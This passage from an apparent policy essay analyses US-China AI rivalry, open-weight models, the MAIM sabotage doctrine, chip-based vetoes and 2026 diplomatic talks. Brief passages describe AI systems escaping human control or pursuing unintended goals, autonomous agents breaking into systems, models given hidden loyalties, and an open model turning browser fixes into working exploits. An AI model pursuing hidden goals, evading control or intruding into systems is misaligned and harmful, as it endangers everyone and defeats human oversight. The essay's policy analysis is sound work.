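Rendall and colleagues admit there are reasons to doubt this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and it might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

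The remaining risk is that humans lose control of AI. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour they want, but they often do not know why a system behaves that way, and it may pursue other goals once it is powerful enough. Preventing this takes time and money, and a race leaves less of both for safety. It also encourages secrecy and discourages the rivals from working together on the problem. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. People disagree about whether such AI would escape human control, but if it did, it wouldn't matter much which country had built it.

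This is a serious objection to a balance of power as well as to a race for primacy. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the two countries were evenly matched at every stage, there would be "basically nothing" to stop either from pushing the technology forward. Equal rivals may prevent each other from dominating the world and still drive each other into danger. The Ottomans could restrain Charles V without any risk that their war would wipe out both sides.

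Whether a strong China is preferable to a long American lead can depend on how much risk the closer contest adds, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer rates American dominance at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, Chinese dominance at 20 and a stable balance at 80. If the United States keeps a long lead, the observer expects a 95 per cent chance of American dominance and a 5 per cent chance of Chinese dominance, for an average value of 58. If China stays strong, the observer expects a 60 per cent chance of a stable balance and a 20 per cent chance of each country dominating, which raises the average to 64. The observer therefore prefers a strong China, despite thinking Chinese dominance far worse than American dominance. Now suppose the closer contest adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster worth 0 and reduces the chance of a stable balance to 50 per cent. The average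 falls to 56, and the observer prefers the long American lead.

Rendall and colleagues want to avoid the AI race and do not argue for a strong China. They doubt that China is racing at all. At least in public, China has shown nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and American companies and officials have done most of the talking about a race. The United States has also loosened its controls on chip exports several times, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that everything depends on winning. But Chinese companies are working hard to build better models whatever their government intends, and Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips.

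Their most practical proposal is to share safety research even with a rival. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to help the other keep control. Sharing safety research would let a state help a counterweight without adding much to the counterweight's power to attack, though research on controlling AI may also make the AI more useful.

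### How the contest looks from China and from third countries

Chinese officials object to American leadership itself. In November 2021 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that American ambition for global leadership "violates the democratisation of international relations", according to RSIS (2021), a school of international studies in Singapore. He was speaking about world politics in general rather than AI. Bequelin argues that China's attitude to AI comes from a history in which science and technology helped rescue the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse. American pressure to hold China back now reinforces that attitude.

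Chinese fear of an American lead in AI has a concrete basis. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared China to someone still sharpening a sword while the other side sets up a Gatling gun. Chinese leaders could see a two-year American lead as the domination that a counterweight is supposed to prevent, even if American AI developers see it as a margin of safety.

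Kumari (2026), writing from New Delhi in *AI slow down*, warns that if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race, other countries may have less influence over its rules, and the two powers' decisions could determine how the whole world governs the technology. On this view, a second great power helps India only if the two compete for its support. If they settle the rules between themselves, India has to answer to both. India also does not see the two powers as equivalent. At the meeting where Wang spoke, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, criticised China's own conduct, and RSIS notes that India does not dispute America's democratic credentials.

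The Indian activist Kavita Krishnan objects to the language of balance altogether. In *Multipolarity, the Mantra of Authoritarianism* (The India Forum, 2022), she criticises fellow leftists who want a multipolar world (one with several great powers instead of American supremacy). She had left the leadership of an Indian communist party that year over its lukewarm support for Ukraine. The party's general secretary had written that a multipolar world would help progressive movements "regardless of the internal character of competing global powers".

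Krishnan answers that authoritarian leaders use the word "multipolarity" for their own purposes. When Vladimir Putin announced the annexation of four Ukrainian provinces in September 2022, he presented multipolarity as freedom from Western attempts to make democracy and human rights universal. Xi Jinping has blamed "universal values" for the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring. People on the left who praise such governments as a check on America help them treat their own protesters as foreign agents. Ukrainians, Uyghurs and Chinese demonstrators suffer as a result, though they had no part in choosing these governments as a counterweight.

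The Lausan Collective republished Krishnan's essay with an introduction that accepts much of the left's case against the United States but denies that that case gives America's enemies "carte blanche". In March 2025 she wrote about the subject again in The Hindu, under a headline about "multiple bullies", according to *Krishnan* (2025), a University of Vermont blog post.

Krishnan was writing about states and did not discuss AI. Her objection is strongest against people who praise the Chinese government, or who keep quiet about Xinjiang because China is useful. It does not show that American power would be safe without a rival. A person can want China to stay able to resist American pressure while condemning its treatment of the Uyghurs and helping those who flee. Krishnan also notes with approval that American supplies to the Soviet Union helped defeat Nazi Germany, but those supplies strengthened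 a tyranny too, which complicates her position. Still, she identifies a harm that admirers of a balance of power tend to leave out. It applies to AI as well, because better Chinese AI would probably help the Chinese police before it restrained the American government.

### Open-weight models as an alternative supplier

For now, China restrains American AI companies mostly by giving their customers an alternative. Suppose a ministry in Nairobi runs its tax service on an American company's model. The company can raise its prices, change its rules, or cut the ministry off if the US government orders it to. The ministry is much less vulnerable to these threats if it can download an open-weight Chinese model, run it on its own computers and get nearly as good results.

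The quality of the alternative depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, which only their developers can run. The overall lag was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, the latest overall figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score and compares the best open models with closed models released earlier. It reports an average gap of 8 points since January 2026, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cyber capabilities, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. These figures do not exactly compare China with the United States, because some American models are open and some Chinese models are closed.

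*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) calculates the lag from a different index of test results. It defines the lag as the time between an open model's release and the earlier release of the first closed model to score at least as high. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. The lag measures how long ago closed models reached the open model's score, so it doesn't show how long the open model will need to reach the best closed model's current score.

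Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number also doesn't show which abilities the open models lack. The lag is four months overall but six or seven in cyber, which supports his point. If AI speeds up research as Cotra expects, a constant four-month lag will mean a growing difference in ability.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. A company can correct, restrict or switch off a model it keeps on its own servers, but once it publishes the parameters, anyone can copy them and run the model without the company's permission or knowledge. This makes the ministry in Nairobi safer in one respect, because neither Beijing nor Washington can take back a model the ministry has already downloaded. Criminals can keep their copies too, and Anthropic notes that users can strip out the safeguards.

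The danger is already measurable. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so anyone could study the fixes to find the flaws. The model produced attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each, and they needed only one click from the victim. This put ordinary users at risk, and they had never been asked whether they wanted a second supplier of AI.

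Many developers want an alternative to American AI models, judging by downloads. According to The Cipher Brief, people have downloaded Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models on them. It also says that Chinese open models are becoming the default for poorer countries that want to run their own AI. Developers who learn to use one family of models tend to keep using it, so early popularity can also influence technical standards. The Trump administration wants other countries to adopt American chips and models together for much the same reason. But people don't necessarily use the models they download, and Anthropic says that businesses still adopt Chinese open models less than the leading closed ones.

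Access to future Chinese models is less secure than access to existing ones. Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories would run short of money, perhaps before the end of the year, and that their models would fall behind some months later. Anthropic observes that Chinese companies seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. It also says they stay close to the frontier partly by using American chips and distilling American models, which makes them dependent on the country they are supposed to restrain. If American companies stopped selling access to their strongest systems, Chinese companies would have less to copy when a counterweight mattered most.

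Open models are therefore a useful check on prices and on threats to cut off customers, but they do little to restrain a government or company that keeps a far stronger system for its own use. Even a freely available model needs chips, and the United States and its allies make most of the best ones.

### A model of moral diversity

Besides preventing domination, another argument for a balance of power is that the future might go better if more people with different values share power over it. *The value of moral diversity*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, uses simple models to estimate how many powerholders would be best.

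It imagines that AI has brought rapid technological progress and that people with power bid for the resources of space. "Bodhisattvas", a term borrowed from Buddhism, want to use as much of the universe as possible for what is truly good. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. "Easygoers", who are much more common, are content once the Milky Way is pleasant and do not care much about distant galaxies. The easygoers bid up prices nearby, while bodhisattvas and rivals divide the rest. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals with equal resources on average, the world achieves this fraction of the possible value:

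*B* / (*R* + *B*)

The fraction is a quarter with one bodhisattva and three rivals, and zero with no bodhisattva. So when there are few powerholders, each additional one is another chance to include a bodhisattva. Once there are enough powerholders that they probably include some bodhisattvas and some rivals, the expected fraction levels off at *p*/(*p* + *q*), where *p* is the proportion of bodhisattvas in the population and *q* the proportion of rivals.

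Forethought then adds "destroyers", who might for instance set off a physical process that wrecks the universe. A single destroyer reduces the total value to zero. For *N* powerholders chosen at random, with a proportion *d* of destroyers, the expected fraction is

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [(1 − *d*)^*N* − (1 − *d* − *p* − *q*)^*N*]

The expression in square brackets is the chance that the group includes no destroyer and at least one bodhisattva or rival. The table uses Forethought's example of one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people. The last column adds one destroyer per 100,000, a rate within the range Forethought considers.

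| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |

Destroyers hardly matter in a small group, because there is almost no value for them to destroy, but in a large group they matter more than anything else. Forethought finds, using its range of guesses about how common destroyers are, that adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000 and does harm after that. It gives this result less weight than its others because it thinks it rather unlikely that one person could destroy so much.

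There are two more reasons to favour a larger number of powerholders. First, they can pool resources for something they all value a little. Suppose each values a unit spent on the shared good at a fraction *m* of a unit spent on a private goal. If all *N* of them contribute one unit, each gives up 1 and receives *m* × *N*, so contributing together is worthwhile when *N* is at least 1/*m*. Forethought thinks *m* could plausibly be as low as one in a million, in which case having up to a million powerholders would be useful. Second, people may think better about their values when equals disagree with them, whereas a lone dictator is likely to be surrounded by flatterers. Most of this improvement comes from the first ten to a hundred powerholders.

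Putting these together, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and 1,000,000. The range depends heavily on guesses, such as how common bodhisattvas are, which Forethought puts anywhere from one person in four to one in a million. The models assume that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people, although members of a group that seized power would probably be much more alike. They also assume that the correct morality always values twice the resources twice as much. They leave out the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimate ways people acquire it, and the kind of person who tends to succeed. Forethought suspects that the best number is above its range.

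The table's values for one and two powerholders are not enough to judge whether China would be a useful counterweight to the United States. The value doubles with a second powerholder, but it is almost zero in both cases, and the model leaves out both a war between the two and a race in which both neglect safety. The effect of adding a second power also depends on what the first is like. Adding a rival to a bodhisattva cuts the value from 1 to one half, while adding a bodhisattva to a rival raises it from 0 to one half. The formula cannot be used to determine which case describes the United States and China, and the two governments would disagree about it.

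Under the model, the number of countries seems to matter less than the number of people who share power within them. Two dictators, one in each capital, would be barely better than one. A single country in which 100,000 people with different values had real power would be far better than either. Forethought concludes that it is especially important to prevent small groups from using AI to seize power. Its argument about reflection gives the most support for having a second power, because Forethought expects some benefit from replacing one like-minded group with several. But the groups have to talk to each other and be willing to change their minds, which may be very hard for governments that regard each other's victory as a catastrophe.

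## Threats of sabotage and mutual vetoes between rival states

A state that cannot match the leader in AI may still be able to sabotage the leader's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a doctrine on this ability and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang had bought an advertisement about winning the AI war two months before the paper appeared.

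The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

### Why a state would sabotage a rival's project

Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and China is well behind. If the Americans lose control of the system, it endangers everyone, including China. If they keep control, they may gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly", which would leave every rival subject to their will. They might, for example, find China's nuclear submarines or build a missile defence that China could not get through. Both outcomes threaten China's survival, so its leaders have a reason to act before they know which one they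 face, even if they think the Americans mean well.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack took place. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These cases are better evidence that governments consider preventive attacks than that one nuclear power would attack another.

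The saboteur's options would form an escalation ladder. The lowest step is espionage, which a state needs in order to know what its rival is doing. The second is covert sabotage, which makes a training run fail or produce a poor model without revealing that anyone interfered. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

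*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but that they must work to keep it stable. It recommends that rivals explain to each other how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a general war. They should also get better at cyberattacks, so that they need not use missiles, and build large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help them distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary services. AI systems might do some of the inspecting, because they could report whether a project breaks the rules without revealing its secrets.

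Both sides should also stay vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a state that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify giant data centres.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on fear rather than shared values. States only need to recognise their situation, which doesn't require a long treaty negotiation. The doctrine applies Madison's reasoning about ambition to governments with no common constitution. But rivals who are frightened enough to attack a dangerous project must also be calm enough to stop once they have disabled it, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep large stocks of chips away from extremists and rogue regimes.

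### Three claims and two conclusions

The most useful examination of the argument comes from Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reduces it to three claims, each of which assumes the ones before it. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and nobody else has anything similar.
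2. China will therefore attack American AI development, and will delay it by at least six months.
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

One conclusion is a prediction that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. The other, a recommendation, is that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to improve their AI slowly and together, under a continuing threat of sabotage, and that people should try to bring this about. The prediction could be right even if the recommendation is wrong, for instance if the threat stopped the United States but carried a high risk of nuclear war. The two countries could also swap roles, and Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason for sabotage than China because Russia cannot compete in AI.

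The claim about China's fears depends on Cotra's argument that a small lead could grow quickly once AI does most AI research. The main objection is that China has nuclear weapons. Its command systems can stay disconnected from outside networks, and even a superintelligence might miss dozens of warheads. If Chinese leaders trust those warheads to protect them, they have little need for sabotage. But if they suspect the warheads will soon be useless, they have a reason to use their strength while they still have it, which makes sabotage more dangerous.

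### Whether a rival can see the danger in time

Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold focused on this problem in his critique, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argued that counts of chips and buildings may miss a sudden improvement in methods, and that a state has to watch several companies at once. The state could overlook a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Spying on the scale required could also look like preparation for an attack.

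Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered his critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They think intelligence services can learn a great deal about AI companies, which have many employees and weak security. Delaney agrees that China has capable spies and that American companies probably can't keep them out. He also expects rapid progress to take months or years, which would give China time to notice. But he points out that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can grow into superintelligence, so they might read accurate reports about an American project and still see no reason to stop it.

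The reply about weak security has a drawback. Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect their models from terrorists and criminals, but a flaw that lets in a Chinese agency may let in others. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might advise American companies against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what the companies are doing. A company that has just built a model capable of designing weapons would find that advice hard to follow.

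False alarms are a greater problem when several states are watching. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect its project to be disabled if "*any* rival" thinks the risk unacceptable. If so, the most nervous government decides what the others may build. Suppose three rivals each have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent.

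### Whether there is a clear threshold

AI progress has no single event that both sides would recognise as they would a nuclear launch. The best candidate is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement and each generation designs the next. But companies will hand over research to AI systems gradually. Delaney describes how the United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time and never give China an obvious occasion to intervene.

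He replies that deterrence can work without a clear line. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and is probably more careful as a result. He adds that a state can reveal its limits gradually. China would begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show the Americans that they were close to China's limit and leave time to negotiate.

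These replies are convincing if progress is slow, but a recursion may be fast. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it could compress ten years of AI development into one. If a rival then took two months to confirm its suspicions and take the first steps of escalation, AI would meanwhile advance as much as it would in twenty months at the present pace. An earlier threshold, such as a limit on the size of training runs, would leave more time and be easier to check. But it would also prohibit many projects that threaten nobody, and an attack on one of those would be harder to justify.

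### Whether sabotage would buy enough time

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who also works at IAPS, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because rivals cannot see each other's progress clearly, have no agreed red line and cannot be sure that an attack would succeed. Nuclear retaliation would reliably destroy cities, whereas sabotage might wreck a building and leave the researchers, the methods and a copy of the model intact. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges in about 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

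A state that expects sabotage could also move its chips underground or spread a training run over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and be vulnerable to sabotage during construction. Delaney adds that China might plant malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The Americans would then hesitate to trust the model with military work, and this doubt might outlast any physical damage.

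The value of a six-month delay depends on what each side does during it. If China is a year behind and keeps working while the Americans repair their data centres, the attack halves the American lead. China would then be using sabotage to win the race it claims to be preventing, and the Americans would have strong reason to sabotage Chinese projects in return. Delaney thinks China might instead offer to restrain its own development, since a government frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on both sides. Much depends on whether China makes the offer before or after the attack.

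### Whether the threat invites war

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) calls the doctrine destabilising and argues that it could make conflict more likely by encouraging states to attack first. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr wrote the paper at RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the armed forces.

The difference from MAD supports them. Under MAD, a nuclear power with well-hidden missiles can wait, because it can still retaliate after an attack. In a crisis, both governments are safer if they do nothing. MAIM punishes a state for becoming strong rather than for attacking. A government that waits while its rival grows stronger may lose the ability to respond at all, so doubt pushes it towards acting early.

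Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM should be compared with the alternative policies. A country that races openly for superintelligence would frighten its rivals whether or not anyone had published a doctrine. A clear escalation ladder with cyberattacks near the bottom at least gives those rivals an option short of war. This is a fair reply to anyone who proposes an American race for dominance, but it is less convincing against people who would rather negotiate limits without adding new threats.

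The outcome would also depend on the American response. Delaney expects most Americans to care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. A president could avoid appearing to surrender by saying that the project had slowed for safety reasons. But giving in to sabotage may look weak, and hawks may prevail. The Americans might also think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence.

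The Soviet Union set a partial precedent in 1969, when it hinted that it might strike China's nuclear facilities. The hints did not lead to war or Chinese disarmament, and they helped push China towards the United States.

### What the odds come to

Delaney gives the three claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent. Since each is conditional on the ones before it, he multiplies them:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

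He describes the result as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions that chance should be higher, because the second claim already includes a six-month delay and the first two claims together come to 42 per cent. The 17 per cent that his result leaves out is the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. War would be most likely in that situation, though not certain. The calculation also has no obvious place for the most successful form of deterrence, in which the United States never starts racing and China never attacks. All these figures are one person's judgement, useful mainly for showing where the argument could fail.

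Whether anyone should want MAIM depends on other quantities. Delaney compares a nuclear war, a negotiated slowdown and an American race that nobody stops. He values each of the last two by multiplying the chance that researchers learn to keep superintelligence under control by the value of the future that follows. Let *a* be that chance after a slowdown and *b* the chance in a race. Let *S* be the value of a future shared with China, and *U* the value of one that the United States dominates. If nuclear war has a value of zero and MAIM leads to it with probability *w*, then MAIM is better than racing when

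(1 − *w*) × *a* × *S* > *b* × *U*

Suppose a slowdown raises the chance of control from 50 to 80 per cent, and an observer values the shared future at 60 and the American one at 80. The slowdown is worth 48 and the race 40, so the observer should prefer MAIM as long as the risk of nuclear war is below one in six. If a slowdown would raise the chance of control only to 60 per cent, it is worth 36, and racing is better even if MAIM carries no risk of war. Someone who values the two futures equally would accept a higher risk of war. People who agree about everything China might do can therefore disagree about whether to welcome MAIM.

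### Why a race may defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the beliefs that make a race to superintelligence look attractive also make it unwise. A government races because it thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a system that powerful would also give rivals a reason to go to war, be very hard to control, and let its owners use it against their own citizens. A government would have to avoid all three dangers to protect itself and its institutions. Rendall and colleagues warn of much the same dangers, but Katzke and Futerman derive them from the belief that motivates the race.

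They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too. The invented values below illustrate this with the results for one state, and the other state's position is the same.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did, so both states would race and end up with 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which many people assume when they say that a race is inevitable.

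The disagreement is therefore largely about the value of racing alone and winning. Katzke and Futerman make a strong case that winning is worth less than it seems because of the risks taken to get there. But a leader who discounts those risks, or who wants to rule without opposition, may still rate that outcome a 5. Each state also has to believe that the other sees the dangers, and either could misjudge this.

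Katzke and Futerman's argument can complement MAIM. A credible threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing alone, and inspections raise *p*. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would last without a threat behind it, and say that the standoff should not continue for decades. Still, someone who accepts Katzke and Futerman's argument might seek inspections first, because threats can reduce the trust that makes holding back sensible.

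### Vetoes built into chips

If each state wants to be able to stop the other, agreeing on a method might be safer. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "joint off-switches" in passing. The most detailed proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and colleagues described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

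A flexHEG adds to an AI chip a small processor that monitors the chip's activity and can stop it, and a sealed enclosure that detects tampering and protects the processor. The processor applies rules, such as a limit on how many chips may work together on one training run. The designs would be public so every country could check them. The parties could update the rules through an agreed procedure. The chip could prove that it had followed the rules without revealing the model or the data.

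Some of the necessary technology already exists. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 chip has features that keep a customer's data private and let the chip prove what software it is running. They also describe chips that estimate their own location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a signed authorisation.

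In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie considered how such chips might support a balance of power. One possibility is a mutual veto. For example, two blocs might each have 100 units of computing power and be able to disable 80 of the other's. If one bloc uses its veto and the other retaliates, both are left with 20. If the other cannot retaliate, the attacker has 100 units to the victim's 20, which is the domination the arrangement was meant to prevent. Each side must therefore still be able to use its veto after the other has attacked.

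Regular authorisation could give each bloc a veto over most of the other's AI. If 80 of each bloc's 100 units of AI computing power needed a new signature from the other bloc every month, either bloc could shut down the other's 80 units by withholding its signature. Attacking the bloc that signs would not help, because the attacker's own chips would stop when their permits ran out. The other 20 units would need no permission and could run hospitals, power grids and other essential services. The weakness is that a lost key or a long network failure could also shut down most of a country's AI, without anyone having decided to do so.

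Another possibility is to share the leading model instead of switching it off. The leading state would install its best model on sealed chips inside the lagging state. The leader could not read the lagging state's questions or cut off its access, and the sealed chips would stop the lagging state from copying the model or removing its safeguards. This addresses the fear behind Delaney's first claim, since he holds that the gap in capabilities matters, not who crosses a line first. The proposal resembles Cotra's rule that companies must sell the models they use internally, except that nobody could later withdraw access.

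The lagging state might still have too few chips to compete even with the same model, a point Delaney makes about China. The leader could give the model a hidden loyalty that nobody knows how to detect, or keep a better model for itself. And if nobody can revoke the lagging state's access, it keeps that access even after using it to plan an invasion.

Nobody has shown that any of this would work against a hostile government. An enclosure that stops a thief may not stop a state with its own chip laboratories, years to experiment and thousands of chips it can destroy in testing. The parties would have to make sure that no factory had added a secret back door and that no secret factory was making chips without the guarantee. Millions of existing chips lack the feature. It is also hard to write rules that a small processor can apply and engineers can't get around, for example by splitting one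 large training run into many that look harmless.

A working veto would be open to abuse. A government could refuse to renew authorisations until its rival gave way over trade or Taiwan. It could also use the veto just before a war to disable the AI that its rival's army relies on. A hacker who stole the signing keys could do the same to both sides. Whoever controls how the rules are changed could turn a limit on superintelligence into a general power over what people may compute. Exempting essential services, requiring several independent bodies to sign, and giving notice before a shutdown would all help, but each would also make the veto slower or weaker against a fast-moving project.

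### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither the U.S. nor China has adopted MAIM as a policy or accepted a veto over its AI. However, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that they had just held their first dialogue on AI. Xi was in Washington that week for a summit with Trump, who had written beforehand that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". According to *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026), Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

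The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but on 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. The two statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

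An incident channel would address one danger that MAIM creates. AI agents have already broken into systems on their own. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo named unauthorised access by an autonomous agent as a likely reason to use the channel. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese data centre by accident, China might mistake it for the first step in a deliberate escalation. A quick and believable explanation could prevent retaliation. But a government that was sabotaging its rival would offer the same explanation, so the channel would work best if China could verify it.

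Triolo also pointed out that both countries still need laws that make companies report serious incidents at home, a shared threshold for telling the other side, and technical staff to run the line. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would resemble the sharing of safety research that Rendall and colleagues recommend.

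Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him referring to "any military decisions" at one point and only to major operations at another. The narrower version could exclude most of what an army does. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Chinese state media were more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety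 risks.

Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI because it might be "too super". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Still, this was a change in his position, as he had previously said that regulation would help China win. A three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin produced only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

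None of these steps limits how quickly either country may develop AI. A promise to keep a human in charge of weapons would not stop a company from automating its research, which MAIM is supposed to deter. The United States is also still trying to stay ahead. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting his government tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Wang published an essay on 22 November about the risk of losing control. VOA quotes him as writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

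### Who has a right to a veto

A state that can credibly threaten sabotage has a veto in practice, but not a right to one. The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. A missile strike on a data centre would be hard to justify under either exception. International law is less clear about espionage and about cyberattacks that destroy nothing, which is another reason a state might prefer them to a missile strike. Gentili might have accepted a well-founded fear of domination as grounds for acting first, while Grotius would have required an injury.

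The moral case for sabotage depends on which danger the state fears. A project that might escape human control puts everyone at risk, and people who face a serious risk of death from someone else's experiment have a strong claim to stop it. The case is less clear when the state fears domination. Delaney counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party falls or if China is no longer a great power. On Gädeke's account, a foreign power that overthrew the Chinese government by force would wrong the Chinese people as well as their rulers. But no country has a right to remain a great power, and a government that sabotaged a rival only to keep its rank would have a much weaker excuse.

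Countries that cannot threaten a rival have as strong a claim to safety as those that can. If superintelligence escaped human control, Brazilians and Kenyans would suffer as much as Americans and Chinese. Yet under MAIM, only states able to damage a rival's data centres would have a veto, which would include Russia but not Brazil. If the right to a veto comes from being exposed to the risk, it belongs to every exposed country, not only to nuclear powers and states with skilled hackers.

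Third countries might still gain, because a great power held in check by its rival could less easily dominate them, and a slower race would leave more time for safety. They would also suffer some of the harms without having agreed to them. A stalemate could delay medicines that they need more than rich countries do. Some data centres that train or run advanced models are on their territory and would be targets in a conflict. Fallout from a nuclear exchange would spread beyond the states that started it.

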